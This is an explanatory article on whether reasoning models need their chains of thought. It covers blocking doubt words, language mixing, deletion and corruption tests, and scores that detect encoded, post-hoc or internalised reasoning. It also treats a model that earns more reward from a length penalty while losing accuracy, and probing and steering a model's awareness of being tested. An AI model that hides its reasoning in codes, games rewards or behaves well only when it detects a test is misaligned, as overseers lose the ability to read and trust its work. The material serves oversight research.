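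d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, measured changes in both directions. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answer the MATH-500 problems and then answer again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 points. Among 320,000 pairs of attempts, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong.

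Those counts mean that the second attempt corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and lost about 23% of the right ones. Accuracy improved because the model started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. If the same rates applied to a model that was right 80% of the time, its accuracy would fall to about 66%. A stronger model would presumably lose fewer of its right answers, and some of these answers would have changed on a second attempt without any cue. Still, a tester who inserts doubt only into failed solutions won't see how many right answers it would have changed to wrong ones. The gain was larger where the model had been most uncertain, which suggests adding doubt selectively. On cryptic crosswords, the gain from the same cue was less than half a point.

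### The doubts that models write unprompted

Most doubts that reasoning models write about their own solutions are false alarms. Kim and colleagues took 320 responses from four models, each containing a doubt with no visible error behind it, and had GPT-5 judge whether the solution was wrong at that point. The solution was wrong in 24.4% of cases on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 15.8% to 37.3%.

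Kim and colleagues reply that an unreliable alarm is better than none when an error gives no other sign. That is reasonable if a false alarm only adds some tokens, but less convincing if it also makes the model give up correct solutions. The precision figure doesn't measure whether that happens.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro looked at something rarer, the moments when a model abandons one approach and takes up another. They examined more than a million attempts at maths problems, crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, mostly by small models that they had trained with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o identified the changes of approach, which occurred in 6.31% of attempts. In the smallest model, attempts with such a change were right 2.57% of the time and the others 16.44%.

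Much of that gap comes from combining the tasks, because the model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle and changed approach far more often there than on the other tasks. On maths alone the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%, and allowing for differences between problems reduced that gap from about 18 points to 8. On crosswords, attempts with a change of approach were right more often, but the difference was no longer clear after allowing for the difficulty of the clue.

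A model may be more likely to change course when an attempt is already going badly, so even the remaining 8 points don't show that reconsidering causes errors. Doubt seems to increase with difficulty. Kim and colleagues found that doubt words were more frequent on harder benchmarks, and that a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote "wait" 75% more often than a 14-billion-parameter one on the same AIME problems.

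The finding that apparent insights rarely help is compatible with the finding that doubt words are useful, because changes of approach are rare while "wait" can be extremely common. In one set of reasoning examples that Kim and colleagues used for training, it appears an average of 77 times per response. Most of those uses cannot be moments of insight, and many are presumably small checks.

The position of a "wait" may indicate what it does. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the answer through the chain of thought to find where it jumps. The model tends to use "wait" before the jump to reopen the problem or try an alternative, and after the jump it usually uses "wait" to recheck a solution it has already reached. The later uses are better candidates for removal, although a final check will sometimes catch a mistake.

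*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a similar idea to block reflections selectively. Reflections that only confirm what the model has already worked out tend to begin with a low-probability word. Blocking "wait" only when its probability was low, with cut-offs up to 0.3, shortened responses and maintained accuracy. A total block would also have removed "wait" where it introduced a useful reflection. If the selective block stopped a reflection the model needed, the model could still introduce it with another likely word.

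### Why blocking hurts in one study and not in another

Kim and colleagues blocked their nine words in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and its 32-billion-parameter counterpart, and scores on maths benchmarks fell by around 10%. Wang and colleagues blocked their 17 words and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared three models on three maths competitions, with five runs each. In these nine comparisons, the largest fall in score was a little over 2 points and the largest gain was 6, while the reasoning became 13% to 31% shorter.

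The choice of models explains much of the conflict. NoWait reports its main maths results on models that it describes as trained by reinforcement learning. When NoWait tested the block on three smaller Qwen3 models that had been distilled, meaning trained to imitate a stronger model's outputs, accuracy fell by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Kim and colleagues' two models were also distilled, so the studies agree on distilled models.

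Size alone doesn't seem to explain why the distilled models were affected and the Qwen3 model wasn't. NoWait's distilled models were smaller, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters against Qwen3's 32 billion, but a distilled model with 32 billion parameters lost accuracy in Kim and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues suggest that distilled models depend on the structure of the reasoning they copied, including the words that hold it together. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. A direct test would compare two models of the same size and origin that differ only in how they learned to reason.

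The word lists differ more than the descriptions of the two studies suggest, sharing only "wait", "hmm", "maybe", "alternatively" and "check". NoWait also blocked "but", "however", "again" and nine others, and did not block "perhaps", "might", "seems" or "actually". Wang and colleagues chose words that were frequent in one model's reasoning, while Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 pick out the words that expressed doubt in proactive corrections. "Wait" appeared in 73% of those corrections and "alternatively" in about 1%.

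The longer list did almost no harm in the reinforcement-learning models, though it should have done more harm than the shorter one if every blocked word were useful. The four words NoWait left unblocked may have been enough to express doubt. Other studies use different lists, so a reported effect of "blocking doubt words" is hard to interpret without knowing which words were blocked. *Inherited, Not Invented* reruns earlier methods with lists of 10, 17 and 35 words, and notes that one published list for detecting doubt omits "wait".

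The limit on response length can also hide a loss of accuracy. NoWait stopped each attempt at 32,768 tokens and marked unfinished ones wrong. Before the block, the three models' responses on AIME 2025 averaged about 15,000 to 16,000 tokens, so some attempts probably hit the limit. A block shortens the reasoning, so some of those attempts can finish and be marked right. This gain can cancel out errors that the missing doubt caused elsewhere. A tester can separate the two effects by reporting how many attempts were unfinished with and without the block, and by comparing accuracy among the finished ones.

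Accuracy also held up less well on some tasks outside mathematics, so a team that looked only at the maths results would have thought the block did almost no harm. On EMMA-mini, a test of reasoning about images, NoWait shortened one model's reasoning by 60% and lowered its accuracy from 34.75% to 27.50%. A second model's accuracy fell by 4 points.

Some of these differences could be due to chance because the benchmarks are small. Five runs of one year's AIME give only 150 attempts, so the fall from 73.33% to 71.33% for one NoWait model is a difference of three attempts. Such a test can't rule out a real loss of several points. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) objects that NoWait's blanket suppression can disrupt reasoning and reduce accuracy. Its competing method lets the model write "wait" and checks, whenever the word appears, whether the model already has enough to answer.

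Kim and colleagues then tried to remove doubt in a way that the models couldn't avoid by rewording it. They told each of five models to solve problems without expressing uncertainty, collected its solutions to 800 problems that it still answered correctly, and trained the same model on those solutions. All five then scored lower on AIME 2024.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Problems solved, out of 30 |
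|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 4, then 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% | 5, then 1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 5, then 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0% | 30.0% | 15, then 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0% | 43.3% | 24, then 13 |

Two of the falls are only two problems each. The 32B model's fall of 11 problems is much larger, but it may be partly due to the settings that control how much randomness goes into picking each word. Before any training, that model scored 50.0%, 70.0% or 80.0% on the same 30 problems, depending on those settings. Kim and colleagues reported the best score for each untrained model. In a related experiment, they tested the trained models only at the least random setting, where the untrained 32B model scores 50.0%. If they did the same here, the like-for-like fall is also two problems, from 50.0% to 43.3%.

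All five models got worse, which would be unlikely if the training made no difference. But as in the self-distillation study, the doubt-free solutions may also have been shorter, and no comparison group was trained on 800 of the model's ordinary solutions.

Training in the other direction, on 800 examples full of doubt words, improved three base models, one of them by a factor of 2.6, but made several others worse. The models that got worse had given those words very low probabilities before training.

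Almost all of this evidence comes from problems that a model has to solve without tools. Kim and colleagues expect doubt to matter less when a model can use tools, because a failed calculation or an unexpected search result can expose an error the model would otherwise miss. Doubt might still help the model decide when to use a tool. A team building coding agents can't use either study's figure as an estimate for its own product, and would do better to test the block on its own model and tasks.

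### Reasoning in two languages

Some models trained on both Chinese and English switch between them in the middle of a solution. Readers find this untidy, and an overseer who knows only one of the languages will miss part of the reasoning. Li, Xin and colleagues studied this switching in QwQ-32B-Preview in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025). The model mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese versions of the MATH500 problems, switching about seven times per problem, but in only 0.6% of its answers to the English versions.

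Some of the language switches have an obvious use. In a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, the model wrote "undefined" in English, which is one token. The two Chinese alternatives take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. The model also used English for technical terms and stock phrases such as "Final Answer". Sometimes it changed language completely when it got stuck, though it often still failed to solve the problem.

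Li and colleagues blocked switching by masking every token from the other language, but left mathematical notation alone. Making the model reason only in Chinese on the Chinese problems lowered its accuracy on MATH500 by 5.6 points (28 of 500 problems). A paired test gave p = 0.0017, so chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than two experiments in a thousand.

Mixing languages helped on one set of maths problems but hurt on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank maths questions from China's university entrance examination, where the model did better when it reasoned only in Chinese. It scored 87.7% on these questions in Chinese and 84.3% on English translations, so switching to English probably moved it into its weaker language.

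A strict language block can also do damage itself, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. When the model is about to write "undefined", the block forces it to use a less likely phrase. A sham control for this could block common Chinese words that have close synonyms, about as often as the language block takes effect. The English prompts can't serve as the control because the model hardly ever switched languages on them, so the block almost never took effect.

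Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, tested more languages by restricting three distilled DeepSeek models to one script at a time while they reasoned about logic puzzles. On puzzles in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, forcing the models to reason in Latin or Chinese script improved accuracy, and reasoning in the puzzle's own script gave the worst results. On puzzles in English, French and Chinese, restricting the models to the puzzle's own script worked about as well as leaving them unrestricted. How much accuracy a model loses when other languages are forbidden therefore seems to depend on how well it reasons in the one that remains. A company that tested the restriction only in Chinese could find no loss and still make its product worse for Hindi users.

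Reinforcement learning may encourage language mixing whether or not it is useful. Li and colleagues followed a small model through training with GRPO, which reinforces whatever appears in above-average responses. Early on, the model's mixed-language responses scored higher than its single-language ones, and mixing became more common. By step 1,200 the single-language responses were scoring higher, yet by step 1,800 every response mixed languages. The reversal in scores could be noise, since few single-language responses were left to compare, but it is also consistent with mixing having persisted after it stopped being useful.

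Li and colleagues tried to predict which language switches would help, instead of blocking them all. They collected thousands of points where the model switched or might have switched, and generated the rest of the solution with and without the switch. They counted a switch as helpful if only the version with it reached the right answer, and harmful if only the version without it did. In the training data from MATH500, 10% of switches were helpful, 4% were harmful and 86% made no difference. In the data from Gaokao Cloze, 9% were harmful, though helpful switches were still more common. Some of these labels will be due to chance, because changing a single word can alter the rest of a solution.

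They then trained a probe to tell the cases apart. Its inputs are activations from five of the model's layers, the direction of the switch, whether the model made it unprompted, and how evenly the model's next-token probabilities are divided between the languages. While the model writes, the probe blocks a switch it classes as harmful and forces one it classes as helpful. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 on Gaokao Cloze. Two-thirds of the probe's interventions on the Gaokao questions favoured English, so it was not simply keeping the model in Chinese.

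The gains are small for the size of the test. Li and colleagues held out about a fifth of the problems in each of five random splits. For Gaokao Cloze, that is about 24 problems per split, so a gain of 2.92 points is less than one problem. On these problems, the probe's good decisions barely outnumbered its bad ones. Using the probe is a promising way to keep the useful part of a behaviour, but the evidence that it works is much weaker than the evidence that blocking the behaviour entirely did harm on MATH500.

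In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose a reasoning language for each question, and these models also improved on maths and on questions about culture. The largest Qwen model improved least in maths, with gains of 0.45 points on grade-school problems and 0.61 on translated AIME problems, compared with 1.08 and 3.89 for a model less than half its size. Stronger models may depend less on choosing the right language. If so, a team would need to repeat the test for each new model, because the habit may no longer be worth keeping.

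## Testing whether long reasoning is needed for the answer

Blocking "wait" removes only one habit from a chain of thought. A developer paying for thousands of tokens per answer may also want to know whether the model needs most of that text. To find out, a tester edits the reasoning, makes the model answer from the edited version, and checks whether the answer changes.

| Edit | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
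|---|---|---|
| Delete the reasoning | The model can answer without writing anything first | The model needs the reasoning, or has never learned to answer without it |
| Cut it short | The model already had what it needed at that point | The model was still working on the problem |
| Paraphrase it | The meaning is enough | The exact wording matters, or the paraphrase introduced a mistake |
| Corrupt a step | The model ignored the step, or corrected the mistake | The model followed the text, perhaps only by copying an answer stated in it |
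| Replace it with irrelevant text of equal length | The content was unnecessary, though the extra tokens may have helped | The content mattered, or the odd text confused the model |

The first test should be to delete the reasoning, because a model that can answer from the question alone will probably still be able to answer after any other edit to its reasoning. The effect of deletion varies a great deal between tasks. According to *Abstract What Varies, Reuse Longer Patterns* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B solved 91% of grade-school maths problems with full reasoning and 25% with none. On word problems about tables, it scored 93% with reasoning and 65% without.

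### Necessity, paraphrasability and substantivity

Counting right answers can miss an effect, since an edit may make a model much less sure of its answer without changing it. Liu and colleagues therefore measure probabilities. The model reasons and answers as usual, and p is the probability it gives to that answer. The tester then edits the reasoning, and q is the new probability of the same answer. Three edits give three scores:

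necessity = (log p − log q) ÷ −(log p + log q), where the edit deletes the reasoning and tells the model not to think

paraphrasability = (log q − log p) ÷ −(log p + log q), where another model rewords the reasoning

substantivity = (log p − log q) ÷ −(log p + log q), where equally long reasoning about an unrelated task takes its place

All three lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 with reasoning and 0.1 without. The natural logarithms are −0.105 and −2.303, so necessity is 2.197 ÷ 2.408, or about 0.91. If the probability without reasoning is instead 0.8, its logarithm is −0.223 and necessity is 0.118 ÷ 0.328, or about 0.36. That looks like a sizeable effect even though the model would still give its original answer four times in five without reasoning.

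The score is misleading when the model is nearly certain, because it depends only on the ratio of the two logarithms. Near certainty, log p is close to zero, and a tiny change in p can double it. A fall from 0.99 to 0.98 gives a necessity of 0.34, slightly more than a fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The raw probabilities should therefore be reported next to the scores. Also, p is the probability of the model's own answer, right or wrong, so necessity will be high even if the reasoning led the model into a mistake it would otherwise have avoided.

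Liu and colleagues designed the scores to detect three faults. In post-hoc reasoning, the model already has its answer and the text merely justifies it. In encoded reasoning, the text carries information through a private code, so rewording the text destroys the information. In internalised reasoning, the model uses the extra tokens for hidden computation and the words are irrelevant.

| Kind of reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
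|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near 0 | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalised | Positive | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Post-hoc | Near 0 | No prediction | No prediction |

A team that wants shorter answers should check that necessity is near zero. Low substantivity alone isn't enough, because a model with internalised reasoning could lose accuracy if it had fewer tokens to compute with.

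To validate the scores, Liu and colleagues trained altered versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on three kinds of puzzle that another small model solved less than 20% of the time without reasoning and more than 90% with it. One version saw the correct answer in its prompt and wrote reasoning anyway. Another wrote its reasoning in a fixed codebook (encoded reasoning), and a third wrote about a different puzzle (internalised reasoning). During training, each score moved away from its starting value in the version with the fault it was meant to detect. The paraphrasing signal was clearest early in training and then tended to fade. The encoded and internalised versions were hard to train without losing accuracy, which may have made some results less clear.

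The tests closely resembled the training, though. When Liu and colleagues deleted the post-hoc model's reasoning, the prompt still stated the correct answer, so the model could answer without the reasoning. To test substantivity, they gave the internalised model the same kind of prompt and irrelevant text it had learned from. The validation therefore shows that the scores can detect extreme faults under favourable conditions. It is unknown whether they would detect a model that relies only partly on its reasoning. Liu and colleagues also warn that a model trained heavily on one format may score artificially high, because removing its reasoning puts it in an unfamiliar situation.

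### The loan experiment

The same problem affects the best-known deletion test of vestigial reasoning. Andy Arditi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to approve or reject loan applications, with a reward that followed a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. The model learned the rule, but its written analysis often discussed other things. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Biddulph predicted that the trained model would make much the same decisions without any analysis. Arditi tested this by starting the model's reply at the point where the recommendation goes.

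The model agreed with the rule 99.5% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning, but only 73.6% of the time when it had to answer at once. The prompt for the immediate answer still asked for an analysis, which the model had no chance to write. With a prompt that asked only for a recommendation, agreement was 81.3%.

Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is vestigial. He argues that once the model can go directly from the application to the decision, it gets the same reward with or without a useful analysis, so nothing pushes it to stop writing one.

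He attributes the remaining drop to unfamiliarity, because the model had never practised answering immediately. The 7.7 points recovered with a more suitable prompt support this explanation. But the drop is more serious when measured against chance. If the rule calls for approval about half the time, a coin toss would agree with it 50% of the time, so the model scored 49.5 points above chance with reasoning and 31.3 without it. It kept a little under two-thirds of what it had learned.

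There could be other explanations for the missing third. The analysis might contain some phrase that the model writes mainly for Canadians and then uses when it decides, a possibility Biddulph raises himself. Or the extra tokens may let the model do more computation. To help separate these explanations, the tester could give the model an analysis it had written for a different applicant, adjusted so that the facts don't clash. If decisions followed the borrowed analysis, the model would be using information in the text. If they still followed the applicant's nationality 99% of the time, only the presence of some text would matter, not its content.

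### Answers settled before the reasoning starts

A probe can test whether the answer is decodable from a model's activations before it reasons. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, gave five small models yes-or-no questions and trained probes on the activations at the last token before any reasoning. They scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing would score 0.5. Every probe scored above 0.98 for spotting anachronisms, while scores for logical deduction ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

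Logical deduction was also the task where reasoning helped most, raising the accuracy of the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65.4% to 89.6%. On anachronisms, the gain was 0.4 points. So the answer was easiest to read in advance where reasoning helped least.

An answer may still change after a probe can read it. Cox and colleagues steered the models along the probe's direction while they reasoned, which flipped more than half of the answers in many settings. Steering by the same amount in random directions flipped fewer, though it also had a noticeable effect in the smaller models. Neither kind of steering flipped many answers in a reasoning model, so the result may not extend to models that reason at the greatest length. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models deciding whether to call a tool. A probe could sometimes read the decision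 before the first token of reasoning, and steering reversed it in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning then often justified the new decision.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how early they could predict the final answers of two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used a probe, cut the reasoning off at various points to force an answer, and had another model read the text so far and try to tell which answer had been reached. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, probes and forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the three methods began near chance and improved together for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS, some gap remained between reading the text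 and the other two methods.

This makes it possible to stop the reasoning early. When DeepSeek-R1 stopped as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, it kept 97% of its accuracy on the recall questions and used 68% fewer tokens. On the science questions, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and halved the tokens. A team would have to decide whether the saving is worth the small loss of accuracy.

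Whether a model needs its reasoning depends on how it was trained as well as on the task. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared models' answers before and after reasoning on multiple-choice questions about common sense, law-school admission problems and science. Distilled models changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 24% for models trained with reinforcement learning to reason and 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. Distilled models were also hurt most when researchers blocked words that express doubt. They seem to start out less certain and to depend more on the reasoning they write, so a company that sells a distilled model can't rely on tests of the larger model it came from.

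An unchanged answer doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out, because the reasoning may have covered an alternative before returning to the original answer. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, confidence in the answer rose and fell during the reasoning even when the final answer matched the initial one.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, tested reliance on the text from the inside. They replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning, and measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of random tokens elsewhere. Their score at each layer is

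(fall from reasoning tokens − fall from control) ÷ (fall from reasoning tokens + fall from control),

with negative values and very small effects set to zero. If the two falls were 0.6 and 0.2, the score would be 0.5. Averaged over layers, it was 0.007 for Phi-4 on general-knowledge questions and 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a much smaller model with training in reasoning. Arithmetic problems that took more computation tended to score higher than easy ones. But a low score is ambiguous, because a model can read its reasoning in an early layer and carry the result to other positions, where a later replacement would miss it.

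### Whether checking the answer is worth the tokens

Much of a long chain of thought comes after the model has found an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,427 maths solutions from each of eight reasoning models and marked every point where a candidate answer appeared. Over 90% of the later reflections did not change the answer, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These reflections used between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

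Models don't seem to do the most checking on the problems that need it most. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that reflective steps often made up a third or more of the reasoning, and that the share was highest on MATH500, which is easier than the AIME problems in the same study. The checks can also be poor. In an analysis of DeepSeek-R1, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that checking after the answer fixed only five failed attempts, all by correcting the format.

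A reason to keep the checks is that a few of them matter a lot. Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer. On MATH500 this cut token use by 49%, but accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so the share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. On AIME 2025 it cut token use by 23%, and accuracy fell by 5.8 points. A second small model, trained to guess from the question which problems would benefit from more checking, reduced the average accuracy loss across five benchmarks from 3.8 points to 2.9.

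Boppana and colleagues give an example in which further reasoning corrected a mistake. DeepSeek-R1 had to predict what a line of Python 3 would print. It first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and by the time it had gone through the options, the probe estimated its confidence at 90%. At step 38 it identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer. Stopping the model at 90% confidence would have produced the wrong answer.

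Such turning points are more common when the model is unsure, but they also occur when it is confident. In responses where the probe's confidence stayed above 90%, about 2% of steps contained backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation, compared with 4.5% in other responses. Given these rates, the claim in the paper's abstract that such steps occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief seems too strong.

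Checking can also be useful as training material. Kang and colleagues took correct solutions, cut them off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and trained two ordinary models on each version. They kept the total number of tokens equal, so the sixth version covered only about half as many problems as the first, but it still gave accuracy about 4 points higher. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, perhaps because each solution showed several ways through the same problem. A deletion test on a finished model can't detect this benefit. A team that plans to train its next model on the current one's reasoning could therefore lose the benefit by trimming the checks, even if they hardly affect the current model's answers.

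### Corrupted reasoning and the last stated answer

When reasoning ends by stating the answer, a mistake in one step can ruin the answer even if the model didn't need that step to reach it, as Garcia (2026) shows in *The Last Word Often Wins*. Corruption tests are therefore unreliable on such reasoning, though they seem more informative than deletion because they can point to particular steps.

Garcia gave Qwen2.5-3B worked solutions to grade-school maths problems and found that the model mostly copied the stated answer. Most of the solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the final third of a solution lowered accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. After Garcia removed just the answer line, corrupting the final third lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

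A further experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, with 300 problems in each condition.

| Accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

When the answer line was correct, the model hardly needed correct reasoning. Garcia takes this as evidence that the answer line dominates, which seems right. But the reasoning still mattered, since correct reasoning raised accuracy from 2% to 40% when the answer line was wrong.

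Larger models may be less prone to copying the answer at the end of the reasoning. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer every time, Phi-4 (14B) did so in 30% of cases, and Qwen2.5-32B in 1%. Part of this trend could come from the test materials, because the 7B model was given a more forceful version of the wrong ending than the two larger models were.

Garcia recommends measuring accuracy from the question alone, checking where the reasoning states its answer, and corrupting every part of the reasoning instead of one. Jia and Mu's method also prevents the model from copying the final line, because it deletes everything after the corrupted step. Replacing the answer line can cause new errors. When Garcia replaced it with "Let me verify this computation", Qwen2.5-7B returned 94 of 100 answers with the sign reversed.

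Even a clean corruption test shows only how a model uses text it reads. These solutions came from the benchmark, and a model that copies the last line of one might still need to write its own. When Garcia checked models as they generated their own solutions, fewer than 5% of the answers were fixed early on. But on recall questions, Boppana and colleagues could often read the answer at once. We would expect this difference if models need the written text for arithmetic but not for recall.

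### Reasoning that nobody can read

Illegible text in a model's reasoning is an obvious candidate for removal. Jozdien's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 often produced it, which raised the question of whether the text was useful to the model. At least for DeepSeek-R1, the illegibility seems to have been caused largely by the company hosting the model.

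In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran the experiment with a different host, using 100 graduate-level science questions with the answer options removed. GPT-4o scored each chain of thought for illegibility. With the original host, the average score was 4.3, and 20% of the chains scored 7 or more. With the new host, the average was 2.3, and none scored above 5. The share of wrong answers also fell from 40% to 29%. Jozdien agreed that a faulty set-up had contaminated the results. A tester who uses an outside host should therefore confirm that the model reaches its normal scores there before interpreting its odd behaviour.

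The rerun also gives some evidence about whether the illegible text helped. On the questions that had produced the least legible reasoning, the original host's model was wrong 78% of the time and the new host's 48%, so the illegible reasoning did worse than readable reasoning. Jozdien replies that it might still have done better than no reasoning, and nostalgebraist, who suspects otherwise, had not tested that. Cutting the chain where it becomes illegible and forcing an answer there would test it. Paraphrasing would not work, because nobody can restate a passage whose meaning is unclear.

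OpenAI's o3 has produced phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In a comment under *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, Biddulph doubts that this is an efficient code, because an efficient code would hardly repeat a word. He thinks the model's style drifted because nothing in training held it to ordinary English. That is plausible, but he is judging the text by how it looks, and text can help a model even if it makes no sense as reasoning. Valmeekam et al. trained some models on records of a path-finding algorithm solving the problem at hand, and others on records from different problems. The models trained on mismatched records did about as well, and in some cases better on unfamiliar tasks. These models learned a narrow task, so the result may not carry over to a general-purpose model, but it does mean that a tester shouldn't delete a passage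 merely because it is irrelevant or unreadable.

### How much length can go

Several recent methods greatly shorten reasoning with no apparent loss of accuracy. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) finds points where a model seems to have enough information, generates shorter continuations from there, keeps those that reach the right answer, and trains the model to prefer them. Responses became 42% to 45% shorter on maths and 23% to 36% shorter on code, while accuracy held or improved. *ExpThink* (2026) uses reinforcement learning that puts correctness ahead of brevity on hard problems. The average number of reasoning steps fell from 218 to 81, and accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. Hesitation words became 79% rarer, so training can remove most of them without the losses that Kim and colleagues saw, at least when it continues to reward right answers.

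A plain penalty on length can make a model much less accurate. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained a model with one billion parameters on a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 for every token. On grade-school maths, the average response shrank from 78 tokens to 29 and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Writing 49 fewer tokens raised the average reward by 0.245, while the lost accuracy lowered it by only 0.183, so the model earned more reward despite getting worse at maths. The model also had little room to shorten its solutions, since 78 tokens is already short.

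Whether long reasoning is needed also depends on the subject. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) shortened the reasoning of strong models and trained smaller models on the result. Accuracy fell earlier and more sharply on maths than on general knowledge and science questions, where even aggressive rewriting did little harm and sometimes helped. In maths, later steps depend on exact quantities from earlier ones, so a missing number can make all the steps after it wrong. Methods that deleted many numbers and operators did worst under heavy compression, and protecting those tokens removed most of their disadvantage.

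Reflections such as "let me check" made up 30% of the steps in the long solutions, yet shortening methods that targeted them did no better than methods that ignored them. Lyu and colleagues explain that long solutions repeat their main argument in different words, so many different cuts leave a complete version behind. A team that removes the checks and sees no loss may have learned only that the text was repetitive. Models trained on shortened reasoning also often still wrote long answers, so any reduction in length has to be measured on the finished model.

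Asking for brevity is even less reliable. In *Abstract What Varies, Reuse Longer Patterns*, prompting Qwen2.5-7B to halve the usual length of its solutions to competition-style maths problems shortened them by 18% and lowered accuracy from 68% to 65%. The same kind of prompt made a Llama model write more.

If a retrained model keeps its accuracy with half the text, the developer knows that the other half can be removed without losing accuracy. The original model may still have used that text, because the retrained one may have learned to do the same work in fewer words or none, which could leave an overseer with less to read. Shortening the reasoning can also worsen calibration. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that a moderate amount of reasoning may leave a model worse calibrated than either none or a great deal. A little reasoning catches slips, and a lot gives the model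 a chance to abandon a bad idea. With a moderate amount, the model has settled on an answer and become confident in it, but has not reasoned long enough to find out that it is wrong.

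## Probing and steering the model's internal states: the case of test awareness

A behaviour can come from an internal state that the model never writes down, and tests that block words or edit reasoning may then miss that state. For example, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Developers could train away a model's remarks that a scenario looks like a test, but its good behaviour may depend on the recognition behind those remarks. To learn what depends on the recognition, a tester has to find it in the activations and weaken it there.

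### Finding a direction and removing it

A simple probe for test awareness takes five steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in whether the model is in a test and are otherwise as similar as possible.
2. Run the model on them and record its activations h at one layer, for instance at the last token.
3. Average the activations for the test prompts, average those for the ordinary prompts, and subtract the second average from the first.
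4. Divide the result by its length. This gives a direction u of length 1.
5. Score new text by u · h, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. Text that scores above a chosen threshold counts as a test.

A tester can also let a classifier learn the direction from labelled examples. The same methods find directions for other behaviours, including refusal.

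Once the tester has a direction, there are two common ways to act on it. Projection removes all of h that lies along u:

h′ = h − (u · h) u.

Steering subtracts a fixed amount α, however much was there to begin with:

h′ = h − α u.

Real models use thousands of numbers per token, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is (4, 5) on test prompts and (1, 1) on ordinary ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The average test prompt then scores 6.4 and the average ordinary prompt 1.4, so a threshold halfway between them is 3.9. A new prompt with activation (5, 5) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so the probe classes it as a test.

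Projection subtracts 7u = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0. Steering with α = 2 leaves (3.8, 3.4), which scores 5, so the prompt still looks like a test. Steering with α = 5 leaves (2, 1), which scores 2 and looks like ordinary use.

Projection overcorrects, because it lowers the score to 0 when the average ordinary prompt scores 1.4. Subtracting 5.6u instead would bring the score to exactly 1.4. Projection can also unintentionally change any other property whose direction is not at right angles to u. For example, suppose later layers use the first of the two numbers as a measure of how formal the conversation is. Projection has cut that number from 5 to 0.8, so the model may become chattier for reasons unrelated to tests.

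### Information that is present but unused

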